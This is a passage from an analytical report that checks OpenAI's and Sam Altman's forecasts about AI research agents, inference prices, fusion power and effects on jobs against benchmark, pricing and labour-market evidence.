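Other parts of the definition did shift, or were at least more modest than the spring coverage had suggested. The Decoder called the planned system an "autonomous" research intern, and a summary of the interview by Will Douglas Heaven, who wrote the MIT Technology Review article, describes it as tackling such tasks independently. By September, the definition specified "well-defined" tasks and a human directing the work. Most human interns also work this way, so the final definition suits the word "intern", but it is much easier to meet than the one readers had in mind in March.

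Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth by usage were using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, warned against reading this as three additional researchers for each person. If five agents spend a day on a dead end, the total rises by five workdays even though the research has not advanced.

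OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. The classifier also left out cases with an uncertain outcome, which would inflate the success rates if many of those cases were failures. When OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

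OpenAI published a follow-up on 18 November with figures for tasks that agents finished without help. The Rundown AI reports that between March and October the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Part of the rise may be due to researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Even so, a month after OpenAI announced its intern, agents working alone were finishing only about a third of the longer tasks. The system could still meet the September definition, which requires that it "can" do tasks of a few days, without specifying a success rate.

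### Checking OpenAI's grade

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI "set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements, and published the grade". OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result, and it cited the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays again in a post about what business customers can afford to do with AI. The objection is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it does not show that the grade is wrong.

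METR's time horizons are the best available measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is a little over three working days, which fits "a few". Running the trend back to early September gives roughly 17 hours, or two working days, though OpenAI's internal models are usually ahead of its public ones. Under the original trend of doubling every seven months, the 50-minute horizon of March 2025 would have grown to only about six hours by now.

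The 27-hour estimate is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, giving a range of about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so some of the early growth in horizons was easier to achieve than it looked. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the early ones.

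A larger problem is that a computer can check the answers to METR's headline tasks, but often can't check research. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below" it a year earlier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with extrapolations from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task length was 33 times what OpenAI's agents managed on real work. People disagree about how to interpret this gap, and some of it may arise because the tasks that staff delegate are messy.

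This evidence supports OpenAI's grade under OpenAI's own definition. In September 2026, agents could do some well-defined research tasks of a few days with a person directing them, but they were not the independent intern that the spring coverage had described.

Outside grading has limits too. In the autumn, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and found that progress on clearly defined tasks was running at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. But Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers cannot check that redacted evidence themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

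### The target for March 2028

The target for a full AI researcher is still open, and OpenAI's descriptions of it differ. In the spring, The Decoder described a system of many agents that could independently tackle complex problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry. The September post describes an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. A system could meet the September description but fall well short of the spring one. Pachocki has said he does not expect AI to be as smart as people in every way by 2028, and does not think it needs to be.

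If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach about 590 hours by March 2028, or 15 weeks of full-time work. That would be long enough for many research projects, provided the gains carried over to work without checkable answers. Safety restrictions could slow OpenAI, although the evidence so far is mixed. When the company restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power it allocated to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2% in a week. However, about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

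Judgment and original ideas are harder to automate. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers complained about "AI slop" and criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

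## The price of AI and its effect on jobs

An automated researcher would change little if it were too expensive for anyone to run. Altman's main claim about affordability, made in *Three Observations*, is that the cost of using a given level of AI "falls about 10x every 12 months" and that lower prices lead to much more use. This is one of his few claims with a number, so outsiders can test it.

### The tenfold rule

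As evidence, Altman wrote that the price per token, the small unit of text by which developers pay for AI models, fell about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. That is faster than the rule of tenfold a year, which would give a drop of about 26-fold over those 17 months. A 150-fold drop in that time is about 34-fold a year.

The figure doesn't fit GPT-4o either. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, and $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. The blended prices below, from Epoch AI, correspond to three input tokens for every output token.

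| Model | Released | Blended price per million tokens | Fall since GPT-4 | Fall at tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 | 5-fold | 15-fold |
| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | $0.26 | about 143-fold | 22-fold |

Altman's number matches the price drop for GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that cost $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Those prices were 200 and 100 times lower than GPT-4's, and 150 is halfway between. He probably had the smaller model in mind and named the wrong one. The mistake only slightly weakens his argument, because his rule is about the price of a given level of ability, and GPT-4o mini was about as able as GPT-4. In Epoch's data, it solved 48% of a set of hard maths problems, compared with 23% for an early GPT-4, but it scored below GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

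One pair of models isn't enough to establish a trend. Epoch found that the price of matching a given benchmark result had fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the result. It compared prices per token, which doesn't account for how many tokens an answer takes. Newer "reasoning" models write out long chains of intermediate steps, so an answer can cost more even when each token costs less.

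*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) accounted for this by multiplying each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. Across all models, the fall was little more than half as large. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (Epoch AI, 2026) also estimated very roughly five- to tenfold, and said Epoch AI's earlier estimate was not ideal evidence. It added that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on them. In September 2026, David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimated the fall at 13-fold a year.

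*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gives the most sceptical estimate, combining 21,024 posted prices with a scale of ability built from benchmark scores. Its index of the price per token at constant ability, which covers the whole market, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), compared with 90% for a tenfold fall. The prices of models already on sale fell by only about 7% a year on average, so most of the decline came from better models entering at similar prices. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

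Part of the disagreement is about whose costs to measure. A developer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves far more than the average price suggests. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the price per token of even the cheapest of the more capable models in Zhu's data fell by only 37% to 57% a year. Newer models may also need fewer tokens for the same task. Epoch found that scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task fell, but had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's 13-fold estimate, too few to refute it.

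Altman's rule was therefore about right for 2023 to 2025 when judged by the cost of getting a fixed result, the measure closest to his wording. It is less clear whether the rule still held in 2026.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the price per token halved about every 1.1 years among cheap models but showed almost no steady trend among flagships. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's flagship in the spring of 2026, cost $5 per million tokens for input and $30 for output. GPT-4o, a much weaker model, had cost the same for input and half as much for output two years earlier.

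Buyers who wait can get the same ability for much less money, but only for some uses. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) compares GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI launched eleven weeks later at a fifth of the price. Luna scored higher on 9 of 23 benchmarks, including 7 of the 10 that involved agents or professional work. On a test of recall from long documents, Luna scored 41.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.5%.

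Total spending can rise while both kinds of price fall. If the price of a task drops tenfold and people run thirty times as many tasks, spending triples. According to *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), Microsoft reported that its AI platform for business customers was processing roughly 30% more tokens each quarter, or nearly three times as many each year. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most advanced models on benchmarks was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew and reasoned at greater length. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

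This growth supports the second half of Altman's sentence, that lower prices lead to much more use. But anyone who took the tenfold rule to mean smaller bills would have budgeted too little.

### "Too cheap to meter"

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chair of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that people's children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". Altman borrowed the phrase for AI. In *The Gentle Singularity* he wrote that intelligence too cheap to meter was "well within grasp", and in July 2025 he said OpenAI looked "about to deliver" it (Fortune, 2025).

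Taken literally, the phrase means that suppliers stop measuring how much customers use. More than sixteen months later, OpenAI still charged developers by the token, and its median researcher was using over $600 of computing a day. On a looser reading, the free version of ChatGPT qualifies, but it had been available since 2022, so Altman would have been predicting something that had already happened. "About to" suggests a matter of months, in which case the prediction failed, but it can't be scored without a date or an agreed meaning.

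He was more precise in the same June essay, writing that the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity" as data centre production becomes automated. He gave the average ChatGPT query as 0.34 watt-hours, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity for a thousand queries costs about 3.4 cents.

AI is nowhere near that point. A one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Spread over five years, the up-front cost is $7.6 billion a year. Electricity is only part of the operating cost, so it makes up at most about 11% of the total. Chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but newer chips usually also do more with each unit of electricity, so hardware and electricity costs can both fall without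 converging. The claim depends on automated construction and has no deadline beyond "eventually", so there is no particular date on which it could be proved wrong.

Altman has been more specific about electricity itself. He first invested in the fusion company Helion in 2014, and in November 2021 he wrote that it had "a clear path to net electricity by 2024", meaning a machine that generates more electricity than it consumes. In July 2022 he wrote that Helion was progressing faster than he had expected and was "on pace" to demonstrate "Q > 1 fusion" in 2024, and to resolve all the questions needed to design a mass-producible generator. Q > 1 means that fusion releases more energy than is put in. The 2022 wording was more confident, but the physical test was easier, because a machine can reach Q > 1 and still lose too much energy to produce net electricity.

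Helion did neither in 2024. Polaris, the prototype it built to produce net electricity, started operating only at the end of that year. In February 2026 the company announced that Polaris had heated plasma to 150 million degrees Celsius, which is a real advance but is not the same as producing net electricity. The forecast "on pace in 2024" was false, though the 2021 sentence could be defended because a "clear path" can exist even if nobody reaches the end of it.

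### What Altman predicted about work

Cheap AI matters for jobs because employers compare its cost with wages. In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman predicted that within five years computer programs that can think "will read legal documents and give medical ...". Within ten years they would do assembly-line work and maybe become companions, and in the decades after that they would do almost everything, including making scientific discoveries.

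The five-year claims reached their deadline in March 2026 and came true if read modestly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI models performed at 60% to 90% in evaluations of professional work that included legal reasoning, and describes such fields as still a great challenge because they require high reliability. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and said that over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. It also said that ChatGPT Health was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. Programs now give advice, as Altman predicted, but he hadn't predicted that they would replace lawyers or doctors.

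His ten-year predictions remain open until March 2031, although many people already treat chatbots as companions. He was much too conservative about science, expecting AI to make discoveries in the decades after 2031. AI was already proving major conjectures in 2026, before general-purpose robots had reached the assembly line.

In the essay, Altman also asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. If that had begun in 2021, prices would have fallen by over 80% by now. American housing and food cost more than they did in 2021. Altman gave no starting date, and in *Three Observations* he wrote only that the price of many goods would "eventually fall dramatically", while land might become much more expensive.

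In April 2022, when OpenAI introduced its image generator DALL-E 2, Altman wrote in a post that the conventional wisdom a decade earlier had been that AI would affect physical labour first, then cognitive labour, and maybe someday creative work. He said it now looked as if the order would be the opposite, and took this as a reminder that predictions about AI are very difficult to make. He also said he firmly believed that AI would create lots of new jobs, but that it would make some existing ones "not very relevant".

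Altman's statements in 2025 were starker. *The Gentle Singularity* lists "whole classes of jobs going away" among the very hard parts of the transition, but also predicts rapidly growing wealth. At a Federal Reserve conference in July, he said customer support would be "totally, totally gone". In September, he told *Die Welt* that he could easily imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in today's economy in the not very distant future.

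| Said in | Prediction | Deadline | What it concerns | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Programs read legal documents and give medical advice | March 2026 | Tasks | True on a modest reading |
| March 2021 | Programs do assembly-line work and maybe become companions | March 2031 | Tasks | Open |
| April 2022 | Some jobs become "not very relevant" | None | Jobs | Unscorable |
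| June 2025 | Whole classes of jobs go away | None | Jobs | Unscorable |
| July 2025 | Customer support is "totally, totally gone" | None | Jobs | Unscorable |
| September 2025 | AI does 30% to 40% of today's tasks | "Not very distant future" | Tasks | Unscorable |

Altman did give a date for one forecast about daily life. In February 2025 he wrote that people would mostly spend their time that year as they had in 2024. He was right, but few people would have predicted otherwise.

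### Tasks, jobs and employment

A claim about tasks requires a list of what people do at work, a way to weight the tasks (by hours or wages, for example) and a standard of quality. It also matters whether the claim is that AI can do the tasks or that it does them. A claim about jobs requires evidence that employers have stopped hiring people for a role, and a claim about employment requires a count of people in work.

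The share of tasks AI does and the number of jobs can move in different directions. Suppose AI takes over 40% of the work of a hundred support staff. If customers ask for the same amount of help, the company needs 60 people. If cheaper support leads the company to offer two-thirds more of it, with AI still doing 40% of the work, all hundred keep their jobs.

AI agents have improved rapidly on the Remote Labor Index, which is strong evidence of progress on tasks, but the index covers one set of freelance projects, not the whole economy. A researcher at Epoch AI tried to forecast when AI would be able to do parts of his work. He gave a 50% chance that by mid-2028 it could transfer an article to two websites without help. He added that automating his sample tasks would not mean he would lose his job.

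Customer support shows the same gap. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by more for less experienced agents. It was an early system that suggested replies to the agents, so the study can't rule out that later systems will replace them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024 and projected a 5% decline over ten years. That is far from "totally gone", though official projections tend to assume gradual change.

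Studies of employment have found some harm to young workers but little overall. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for shocks to individual firms. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such fall.

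*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records. It found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. The data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much.

The two findings can both be true, because a firm can stop hiring junior workers without cutting the pay or hours of its existing staff. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, fits that explanation. Using a US household survey, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers highly exposed to AI. Young people were about 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, but this result was barely statistically significant.

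At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that some companies were "AI washing", or blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, but that AI really was displacing some workers. He expected the effect on jobs to become noticeable in the next few years. Wark's figures would put the change between about 2028 and 2031.
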